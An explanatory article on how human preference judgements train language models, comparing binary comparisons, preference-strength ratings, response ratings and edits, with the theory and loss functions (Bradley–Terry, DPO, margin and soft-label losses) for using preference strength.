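# Preference-Strength Ratings and Edited Responses in Human Feedback for Language Models

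## How human judgements are used to train language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, so that people prefer its responses. Annotators, usually paid contractors, judge the model's responses, and a training procedure uses their judgements to change the model. The standard procedure uses only the simplest kind of judgement, a binary comparison, in which a person says which of two responses to the same prompt is better. People can also give a preference-strength rating by saying how much better one response is, for example "slightly better" or "much better", or they can edit a response into one they would accept.

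RLHF is part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of web text. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it and released at the end of 2022.

### From a judgement to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the template for later versions of this process. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers, which gave them a starting model. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking gathers comparisons quickly, since four ranked responses contain six pairs and nine contain 36.

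An annotator might compare two responses to a prompt that asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A is "Boil it for six minutes, then cool it under cold water." Response B is "Great question! Boil the egg for twelve minutes, then peel it and serve with salt." Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk, so the annotator picks A.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the starting model by replacing its last layer, so that it read a prompt and a response and returned one number instead of more text. Write that number as $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The annotator never supplied a number, so the training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

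$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. It depends only on the reward gap, which is the score of A minus the score of B. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

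Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 1. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the annotator picked A, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if the annotator picked B. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case. If many annotators judged the same pair and split 73 to 27 in favour of A, the gap would settle at 1. When only one person judges a pair, there is no split to fit, which limits what binary data can reveal about the size of a difference.

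The last step trains the policy, the name in reinforcement learning for the model that chooses what to do, here the language model itself. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator takes part at this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

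where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the second term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy would drift towards unusual text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

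The size of the reward gap matters as well as its sign. The policy that best satisfies the objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If A and B are equally likely under the starting model and $\beta$ is 1, a gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, and a gap of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely. A reward model that orders every pair correctly but gets the gaps wrong will still push the policy too far on some prompts and not far enough on others.

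The process worked well enough to become standard. A model trained this way had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but annotators preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Direct preference optimization

The same objective can do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, the formula for the best policy runs backwards, from probabilities to rewards:

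$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The remaining part of each reward, called the implicit reward, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a predicted probability of only 53% that A is preferred, so training on that pair would continue.

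Neither this loss nor the reward-model loss above accounts for whether the annotator thought A was slightly better or far better, although later variants of both do.

### One pair, four kinds of judgement

The binary comparison is one of at least four ways to judge the two egg answers.

| Format | The annotator's judgement | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary comparison | A is better | The order of the two | How much better, why, and whether either is good |
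| Preference-strength rating | A is much better | The order and a rough size of the difference | Why, and whether either is good |
| Response ratings | A gets 5 out of 5, B gets 2 | A level for each response | Why, and differences finer than one step of the scale |
| Edit | In B, delete "Great question!" and change "twelve" to "six" | Where B falls short, and wording that repairs it | Any view of A, and which change mattered more |

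Annotation teams often already record how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better" as the most common way to gather preferences. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators must choose one response. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on the Claude models, but used only which response was preferred when it trained the reward model. A developer in that position already collects strength ratings, but it is unclear whether they are worth using.

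Strength labels are hard to classify as ordinal or cardinal feedback. Ordinal feedback gives only an order, while cardinal feedback gives differences whose sizes can be compared and added. "Much better" expresses a stronger preference than "slightly better", but the words don't specify whether it is twice as strong or ten times as strong. Anyone designing a training method that converts the labels to numbers has to choose how far apart to place them.

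Response ratings look more like cardinal data. Unlike comparisons, they distinguish a pair of responses both rated 2 from a pair both rated 5. A comparison would record either pair as a tie, although the low ratings indicate a problem with the model. A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons afterwards, but cannot recover ratings from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 for each response. They used these ratings in evaluation and trained the reward model on the rankings.

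An edit produces an edit pair, the draft and the corrected version. A developer can treat the pair as a comparison, assuming that the person prefers their own version, or train the model to write the corrected text. The edit cost, which is the amount of changed text divided by the length, can also serve as a measure of preference strength. Here the annotator deleted two of the fifteen words and replaced one, for an edit cost of 0.2. The greeting contributes twice as much to that figure as the cooking time, although the cooking time is what spoils the egg. Edit cost can therefore understate how serious an error is when a small slip has large consequences.

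### Why early work settled on comparisons

People first gave feedback as scores. In an early system called TAMER, they scored an agent's actions as it worked, and the system learned a reward model from the scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned to comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as an even split in training, or say that they could not compare them, which removed the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

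The researchers gave two reasons for asking people for comparisons instead of scores. The main one was that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. The other was that comparisons have no scale, which avoids a problem with fitting scores. The usual method minimises the squared error, so the largest rewards dominate when rewards vary widely in scale. A 10% error on a reward of 300 counts a hundred times as heavily as a 10% error on a reward of 30.

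The researchers trained some reward models on comparisons and others on total scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to roughly its sign, the two methods gave different results, but neither was consistently better. Because the scores came from the tasks' own reward functions and contained no human error, the result supports the worry about scale but doesn't show whether people score inconsistently. The researchers also warned that reducing rewards to their sign would not suit the robot tasks, because relative magnitudes matter there.

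Their version of the Bradley–Terry model also allowed for error. It assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between the two options. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for language models does not include this allowance.

Researchers left the claim about human consistency largely unexamined as the method moved from games to text. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating how reliable they were. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had already tested this for machine translation in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their study, 16 university students rated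 800 translations from German on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Some students used higher or lower parts of the scale than others. After the researchers adjusted each student's ratings to a common average and spread, agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28. Comparisons cannot be adjusted in an equivalent way. A reward model trained on the adjusted ratings also tracked translation quality better than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons. The groups were small and judged single sentences, which differs from judging long chatbot answers. Even so, the result shows that the preference for comparisons began as a reasonable practical choice, without proof that people cannot give useful numbers.

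### Where human preferences still matter

Much of post-training no longer needs human annotators. In mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and for much of the rest, developers ask a strong AI model to choose between responses. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. AI preferences do about as well as human ones in academic experiments, but leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data.

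Bias is hard to remove by collecting more data. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the output of related models. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that AI models associate with engaging answers to real engagement on online platforms, and found that a consistent AI preference can differ from what users respond to.

Researchers also use human choices to test and train AI judges. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores AI judges of websites by how often they agree with people, and notes that a reward model with enough data from the same domain can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses preference pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately against written criteria, so that the scores reproduce the human ranking. The relative importance of written criteria changes with the situation,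 and an AI judge given the criteria would have to infer their weights itself. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a reward model trained on human choices between plans for repairing harm.

Each judgement costs a dollar or more, so there is a good case for getting more information from each one. An annotator who has read both egg answers can say that A is much better, or correct B, without rereading them. But one annotator may say "much better" where another says "slightly better", the same annotator may answer differently next week, and a careful correction takes longer than a click. Is the added information useful enough to justify the noise and the cost of collecting it?

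## What binary comparisons can and cannot reveal

Developers have to choose between models using annotators' choices between responses. A round of training usually improves answers to some prompts and worsens answers to others, so choosing a model means deciding which prompts matter more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no number of purely ordinal comparisons can resolve these trade-offs.

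### The impossibility theorem

Their example compares two candidate models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons. But a developer who values the medical fix at 100 and each style gain at 0.2 should prefer A, because B's two style gains add up to only 0.4.

The comparisons do not record those numbers. Another developer, who sells a proofreading tool, might value the medical fix at only 0.3. The two developers would agree about which response is better on every prompt, but they would need different models.

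| | Better model | Value to the first developer | Value to the proofreading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fix | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Spelling gain | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Style gain | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Best model overall | | A | B |

The proof has the same structure. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes a set of binary comparisons $D$ and returns one model from a set of feasible models. Whitfill and Slocum need only two feasible models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, which differ on two prompts. $\pi_1$ has the better response to one prompt and $\pi_2$ has the better response to the other. The proof then takes two preferences over models that agree on each prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so that

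$$\pi_1 \succ^{(1)} \pi_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_2 \succ^{(2)} \pi_1, \qquad\text{yet}\qquad D^{(1)} = D^{(2)}.$$

The data are identical for both preferences, so $f$ returns the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Therefore no method that uses these data can find the best feasible model for every possible preference, whether it is DPO, RLHF with a separate reward model or a future method. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they would also be the same for both preferences.

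The theorem doesn't show how often a procedure will fail, or how badly. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. Mislabelled pairs or poor generalisation could explain some of these increases, so the 27% doesn't measure how many trade-offs were unavoidable.

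### What willingness to pay would add

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. If an annotator would pay $w$ to move from response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

and the policy then maximises the average reward. Their second theorem is that, with enough data, this procedure always selects the most preferred feasible model.

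The proof starts from a result in the economics of choice under uncertainty. If a developer's preferences over models obey four axioms, then some function $r$ gives every model a total value that matches those preferences:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

If money measures value, each payment equals a difference between two values of $r$, so fitting the payments recovers $r$ up to a constant for each prompt. Those constants add the same total to every model, so they cannot change which model is best. Whitfill and Slocum also show that two reward functions rank all models identically only when $r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x)$ with $a > 0$. The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts, but the scale $a$ must be the same for all of them, and ordinal comparisons don't supply that common scale.

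The four axioms come from expected-utility theory. Completeness means that the developer can rank any two models, and transitivity means that a developer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity is more demanding because it rules out absolute prohibitions. A developer violates it by refusing any number of style gains that brought even a tiny chance of one more dangerous answer, since no finite penalty could represent that developer's aversion to the answer. Independence makes gains add up across prompts, so it fails for a developer who could survive one medical error but would lose a contract over the second.

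The theorem also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), an economics paper, relies on the same approximation and gives two conditions for it, small stakes and a smooth utility function. The assumption is therefore weakest on high-stakes prompts, where preference strength matters most. A corrected misspelling easily meets the conditions, but a fatal dose does not, because nobody can pay more than they have, and the amount would depend on the annotator's wealth as well as on the harm.

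The theorem requires data on every prompt and every pair of responses, which no real dataset has. It also concerns the preferences of a single developer, although the payments come from annotators. Because it doesn't address how to combine the views of people who disagree, it needs annotators who answer as the developer would.

Whitfill and Slocum put different annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. With one annotator, this is harmless because it only changes $a$. With several, it works only if they judge similar mixes of prompts. If one annotator saw only medical prompts and another saw only style prompts, the division would give both sets of amounts the same spread and erase the difference that the payments were meant to measure.

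Ordinary ratings don't meet these conditions. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a score of 5 on a five-point scale doesn't mean five times as much as a score of 1.

### Whether noisy choices reveal strength

The main reply to the impossibility theorem is older than the theorem. The proof treats annotators as perfectly reliable, always choosing the response they prefer. Real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close. If they choose A over B with probability $p$, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap gives

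$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Under this model, the two developers in the table would produce different data. Annotators would pick the safer response to the medical prompt about 57% of the time if the gap were 0.3, and practically always if it were 100. Enough repeated comparisons would show which developer's preferences the data reflect.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turned this idea into a general method. It compares a new item repeatedly with one fixed item, averages the answers, and converts the average into a reward. It skips these comparisons when earlier answers already determine the reward closely enough. They proved that an algorithm designed for numerical rewards can learn a nearly optimal policy from the converted rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability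 in Reward Learning*, had found that, under the same assumption, unlimited noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than unlimited noiseless ones, because a person who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the items.

Measuring a large gap this way takes many labels. With $n$ labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. If annotators reject a response 90% of the time, 100 labels give an error of about 0.33. If they reject it 99.9% of the time, the same precision takes about 9,000 labels. No realistic number of labels would distinguish a gap of 50 from a gap of 100. Wang and colleagues' bound has the same weakness, since the number of comparisons grows as the curve linking gaps to choices flattens.

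More binary labels give a better estimate of how often annotators prefer a response, but they don't show how much the preference matters. Suppose that annotators reject a misspelt response 90% of the time, because one in ten reads too quickly to notice the mistake. They also reject a response with a dangerous dose 90% of the time, because one in ten doesn't know the safe dose. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same score gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Whitfill and Slocum make this argument with a misspelling and dangerous medical advice that annotators reject almost every time.

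Writing the noise into the model shows what has gone wrong. Let $\Delta u$ be the true difference in value between two responses, and let $s$ be the scale of the annotators' errors on that prompt. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta u}{s}\right), \qquad \ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\Delta u}{s}.$$

Choice frequency determines only the ratio of the difference to the noise scale $s$. A difference of 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.09 gives a ratio of about 2.2, and so does a difference of 100 with a noise scale of 45. Choice frequency therefore measures importance only if $s$ is the same on every prompt. If $s$ varies, each prompt has its own unknown scale, and we again lack the common scale needed for trade-offs.

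This affects the trained model. Suppose both responses in each pair are equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 1. A gap of 2.2 on both prompts produces a policy that misspells the word and gives the dangerous dose each 10% of the time. With the true gaps of 0.2 and 100, the best policy would misspell the word about 45% of the time and almost never give the dangerous dose.

Payments are less sensitive to this problem. If annotators' errors in stating an amount average out to zero, bigger errors on medical prompts make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With binary choices, bigger errors shrink the estimated gap.

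In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), Zhao, Dai and Awasthi object that nobody can verify the assumed link between noise and strength, and that a developer would have to know its exact form in advance. Wang and colleagues had themselves proved that the form matters, since the best policy can remain undetermined even with just two candidate curves that fit the same choice frequencies.

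Zhao and colleagues also show that knowing the form of the choice model may not be enough to recover how much better one response is than another. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of both values. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a 90% preference for the first response, and so do values of 0.09 and 0.01, although the difference between them is ten times smaller.

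Whitfill and Slocum also object that most pairs in real datasets have only one label, which gives no choice frequency to convert. This is true for a pair on its own, but a reward model also learns from similar pairs. If annotators reject 90% of misspelt responses across a dataset, the model can learn a reward gap of about 2.2 for misspellings in general. The estimate depends on which pairs the model treats as similar. It also mixes one person's uncertainty with differences between people, since the labels usually come from several annotators.

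### When the order is enough

A developer doesn't need to know how strong preferences are if the model can learn the best response to each prompt without affecting its responses to other prompts. Total value is then highest when the model gives the best response to every prompt, and a ranking of responses is enough to identify the best ones. The KL penalty already breaks this condition because it makes the size of the reward gap between responses matter.

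Strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action that is always mediocre and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Wang and colleagues give a numerical version. One option leads to the best or the worst of three outcomes with equal probability, and the other always leads to the middle one. If the outcomes are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, the gamble averages −0.25, so the certain option is better. If they are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble averages 0.25, so the gamble is better. A person who never makes mistakes would give the same comparisons of the three outcomes in both cases. The same problem arises when a language model samples its responses at random, because a policy that sometimes gives excellent answers and sometimes terrible ones is also a gamble.

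Limited capacity creates trade-offs even without randomness. Zhao and colleagues picture a trained model as a set of strategies learned in its initial training, with later training deciding which strategy to use for which prompt. There are far more prompts than strategies, and the model cannot always tell which strategy suits a prompt. In the simplest case it has to use one strategy for everything. With numbers filled in, their example looks like this:

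| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C is the best default, although it doesn't come first on any prompt. Standard RLHF rewards the strategy that wins the most comparisons, so it selects A.

Zhao and colleagues think that this happens when models learn to reason. Backtracking, in which a model rechecks its steps for mistakes, wastes time on easy problems but improves results on hard ones. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator and preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. That choice is reasonable for a single question that both answers get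 right, but repeated across a dataset, it would discourage a habit that helps on harder ones. The test does not show whether human annotators have the same preference.

Their impossibility theorem quantifies the failure that Whitfill and Slocum identified. For any model with $m$ strategies and any training method that uses noiseless comparisons, there are values for which the best reachable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. This is a worst case, and a typical loss could be much smaller.

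Zhao and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from voting theory, which shows that adding a number of cardinal questions proportional to only $(\log m)^2$ can keep the loss within a constant factor. Annotators could supply this information by flagging especially poor responses or stating how strong some of their preferences are. They also suggest telling annotators to call a tie unless one response is significantly better, which would suit tasks where success is roughly all or nothing. If the mathematics carries over to real training, a developer may not need strength ratings on every pair. However, the result assumes accurate answers and does not specify how large the constant is.

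Even well-measured strength can disappear during policy training. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two responses, the better one gets a score of 1 and the worse one gets −1, whether their original scores differed by 0.2 or 100. With more responses, this step keeps the relative distances within a prompt but removes differences in scale between prompts. A developer who collected strength ratings to set priorities across prompts could lose much of the ratings' benefit here.

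Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, also discarded the distances between the rewards for responses to the same prompt. Their method scores the best response 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly in between. They trained three models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks including summarisation and chat. The models reached higher rewards than they did with GRPO, and AI judges preferred their responses at most stages of training. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models trained on comparisons get the order of responses right more reliably than the distances between them.

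Those results are a reason to distrust gaps inferred from binary choices, but they don't show that better-measured gaps would be useless. A win rate also gives equal weight to a misspelling and a dangerous dose, so it could fail to reflect the problem that concerns Whitfill and Slocum. Part of the faster learning may come from larger updates. By Choi and colleagues' formula, their scores make the squared size of the random part of each update about 1.7 times as large when there are eight responses per prompt.

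### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators can also provide a common scale without using money, by judging whether A's advantage over B is greater than C's advantage over D. Kaufmann and colleagues, who train reward models on rankings of preferences by strength, base their method on a theorem by Suppes and Winet. Under certain conditions, a complete ordering of utility differences determines the utilities themselves, except for the choice of zero and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, measure the same temperatures with a different zero and unit.

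A procedure of repeated halving shows why this works. Give the worst response a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Then look for a response $M$ such that the best is preferable to $M$ exactly as strongly as $M$ is preferable to the worst:

$$1 - u(M) = u(M) - 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A response halfway between $M$ and the best has a utility of 0.75, and one halfway between $M$ and the worst has 0.25. After $k$ rounds, the procedure can estimate any response's utility to within $1/2^k$ without asking the annotator for a number.

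The theorem needs a rich enough set of responses to supply these midpoints, and the two developers in the first table show why. Both rank the medical fix above either style gain, since 100 and 0.3 are each more than 0.2. Ordering the three preferences by strength therefore doesn't distinguish the developers. Adding a pair of responses that differ by two steps of 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total, does. The first developer would call the medical fix the bigger improvement, since 100 is more than 0.4, while the proofreading developer would choose the two steps, since 0.3 is less. The theorem also requires that no difference is infinitely larger than another, and that the annotator's answers reflect the true order of the differences.

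Choices between gambles can also reveal preference strength. Skalse and colleagues include them among their data sources, and draw on a classic result that such choices determine utility except for its zero point and unit. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and getting A with an 80% chance and C otherwise, then B lies 80% of the way from C to A. Each question still has a binary answer. Standard data lacks this information because annotators compare single responses to the same prompt, so they never weigh one prompt against another. A developer could also ask directly whether the medical fix is worth more than both style gains together.

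Questions like these are hard to answer, and a dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains 499,500 pairs of comparisons to ask about. Strength ratings are an easier substitute. If an annotator marks 500 preferences "much better" and 500 "slightly better", the labels order 250,000 of those pairs without any extra questions, although they don't give the order within each group.

This works only if "much better" means the same thing on every prompt. An annotator might rate a response "much better" for correcting a misspelling because that is the only difference between the two responses, and do the same for a corrected dose. The ratings would then have a different scale on each prompt, just as choice frequencies do when the amount of noise varies.

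## How a strength rating enters the training loss

Suppose an annotator marks answer A "much better" than B. To train on that label, a developer must convert the words to a number, commonly 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and then decide where the number goes in the loss. That decision affects how strongly the label changes the reward model, when it stops changing it, and how much weight it gets relative to other people's labels.

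Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $m$ is the strength. Training on a label changes the gap in proportion to the negative of the loss's slope with respect to $\Delta$, called the push here. A positive push widens the gap, and a negative push narrows it. For the plain Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the push is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator didn't make. The table compares five losses for a label of strength 3.

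| Loss | Formula | Push | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label, with $p=\sigma(m)$ | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p-\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.22 | −0.04 |
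| Squared error | $\tfrac12(\Delta-m)^2$ | $m-\Delta$ | 2 | −2 |

### Margins and weights

At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses both have gradients about three times as large as the plain loss. At a gap of 5, the margin loss has a gradient six times as large as the scaled loss. The margin loss continues to widen the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and its gradient falls to one half only when the gap reaches the margin.

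The scaled loss mostly reweights the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and likened it to sampling strongly preferred pairs more often. Including a pair three times gives it more weight relative to the rest of the dataset, but doesn't change the reward gap that training on that pair alone would produce. If annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair and all rate their preferred response "much better", training on that pair alone produces a gap of 1 with the scaled loss and about 3.5 with the margin loss.

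Wang, Bukharin and colleagues prefer scaling because the margin loss can be high even when the model ranks a pair correctly. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the margin loss is 2.13, more than the plain loss for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 1. They worry that this could move the model away from correct predictions. It can't do so on the pair itself, because the gradient always widens the gap, so any damage would have to come through other pairs that depend on the same parameters. Scaling penalizes bad mistakes more heavily than the margin does. If the model prefers the wrong response by 3, the gradient with respect to the gap has size 2.9 under the scaled loss and 1.0 under the margin loss. They also expect scaling to reduce the effect of annotation errors, because people make more errors on slight preferences, which get the least weight. However, if an annotator clicks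 the wrong end of the scale, that error gets triple weight.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) gives a probabilistic reading of the margin loss. If people perceive each response's reward with random noise of the kind that produces the Bradley–Terry model, then $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ is the probability that the perceived difference exceeds $m$. The margin loss therefore suits a label that means "at least 3 apart", but it also treats "slightly better" as "at least 1 apart", with no upper limit. For a pair with a gap of 5, the three labels would have probabilities of 98%, 95% and 88%. These can't be the chances that an annotator picks each label, because they add up to more than 100%.

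Amini and colleagues use the margin in DPO, where its size must be chosen more carefully. The implicit reward gap is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the preferred response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor must be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to reach a margin of 1, and about ten trillion to reach a margin of 3. Their method multiplies the strength by a constant that the developer tunes, and setting the constant to zero gives ordinary DPO.

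### Targets for the gap

The plain, margin and scaled losses never stop pushing entirely, because each reaches its minimum only at an infinite gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes a model prone to overfitting, and that a slight preference should correspond to a probability well below 1. They turn the strength into a target probability,

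$$p = \sigma(\gamma m),$$

and train the model to predict it. The push disappears when $\Delta = \gamma m$ and reverses beyond that point. The developer tunes $\gamma$. A very large value brings back the plain loss, while a value of zero treats every pair as a coin toss. The method works for both reward models and DPO, and their chat models trained with it generally scored higher than ones trained with ordinary DPO.

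Squared error can aim at the same gap, but its push grows with the distance from the target. If an annotator clicks "much better" for the wrong response and the model correctly prefers the other by 3, squared error pushes toward the mistaken label with a force of 6, compared with 0.9 for a soft label. Whitfill and Slocum use squared error for willingness to pay, which has a real unit. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) points out that IPO, a DPO variant, also uses squared error but sets the same target for every pair. The paper also covers SLiC, whose hinge loss pushes with constant force until the gap reaches a fixed margin, and then stops.

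Some of these losses belong to one family. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes generalised Bradley–Terry models, in which the annotator reports a strength on a continuous scale instead of making a choice. If the scale contains only −1 and 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If strengths follow a bell curve, fitting the model amounts to squared-error regression.

A developer can also train the model by regression on ratings of individual responses, without using pairs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicting which response people prefer. However, if two responses both receive a 3, their ratings give the model no information about which is better.

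### Strength as a forecast of agreement

Soft labels need a reason for choosing one target probability over another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, supply one by defining the label as an estimate of how many people would prefer the response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer it. Their only assumption is that labels are right on average. If $Z$ is the number attached to a label, then

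$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

Under this assumption, finer labels have the same average as binary labels but less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also record a tie as 0.5, they could choose 1 with probability 60% and 0.5 with probability 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

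Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that any such scale gives a Rademacher complexity no higher than binary labels do. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new data. The result also holds for DPO.

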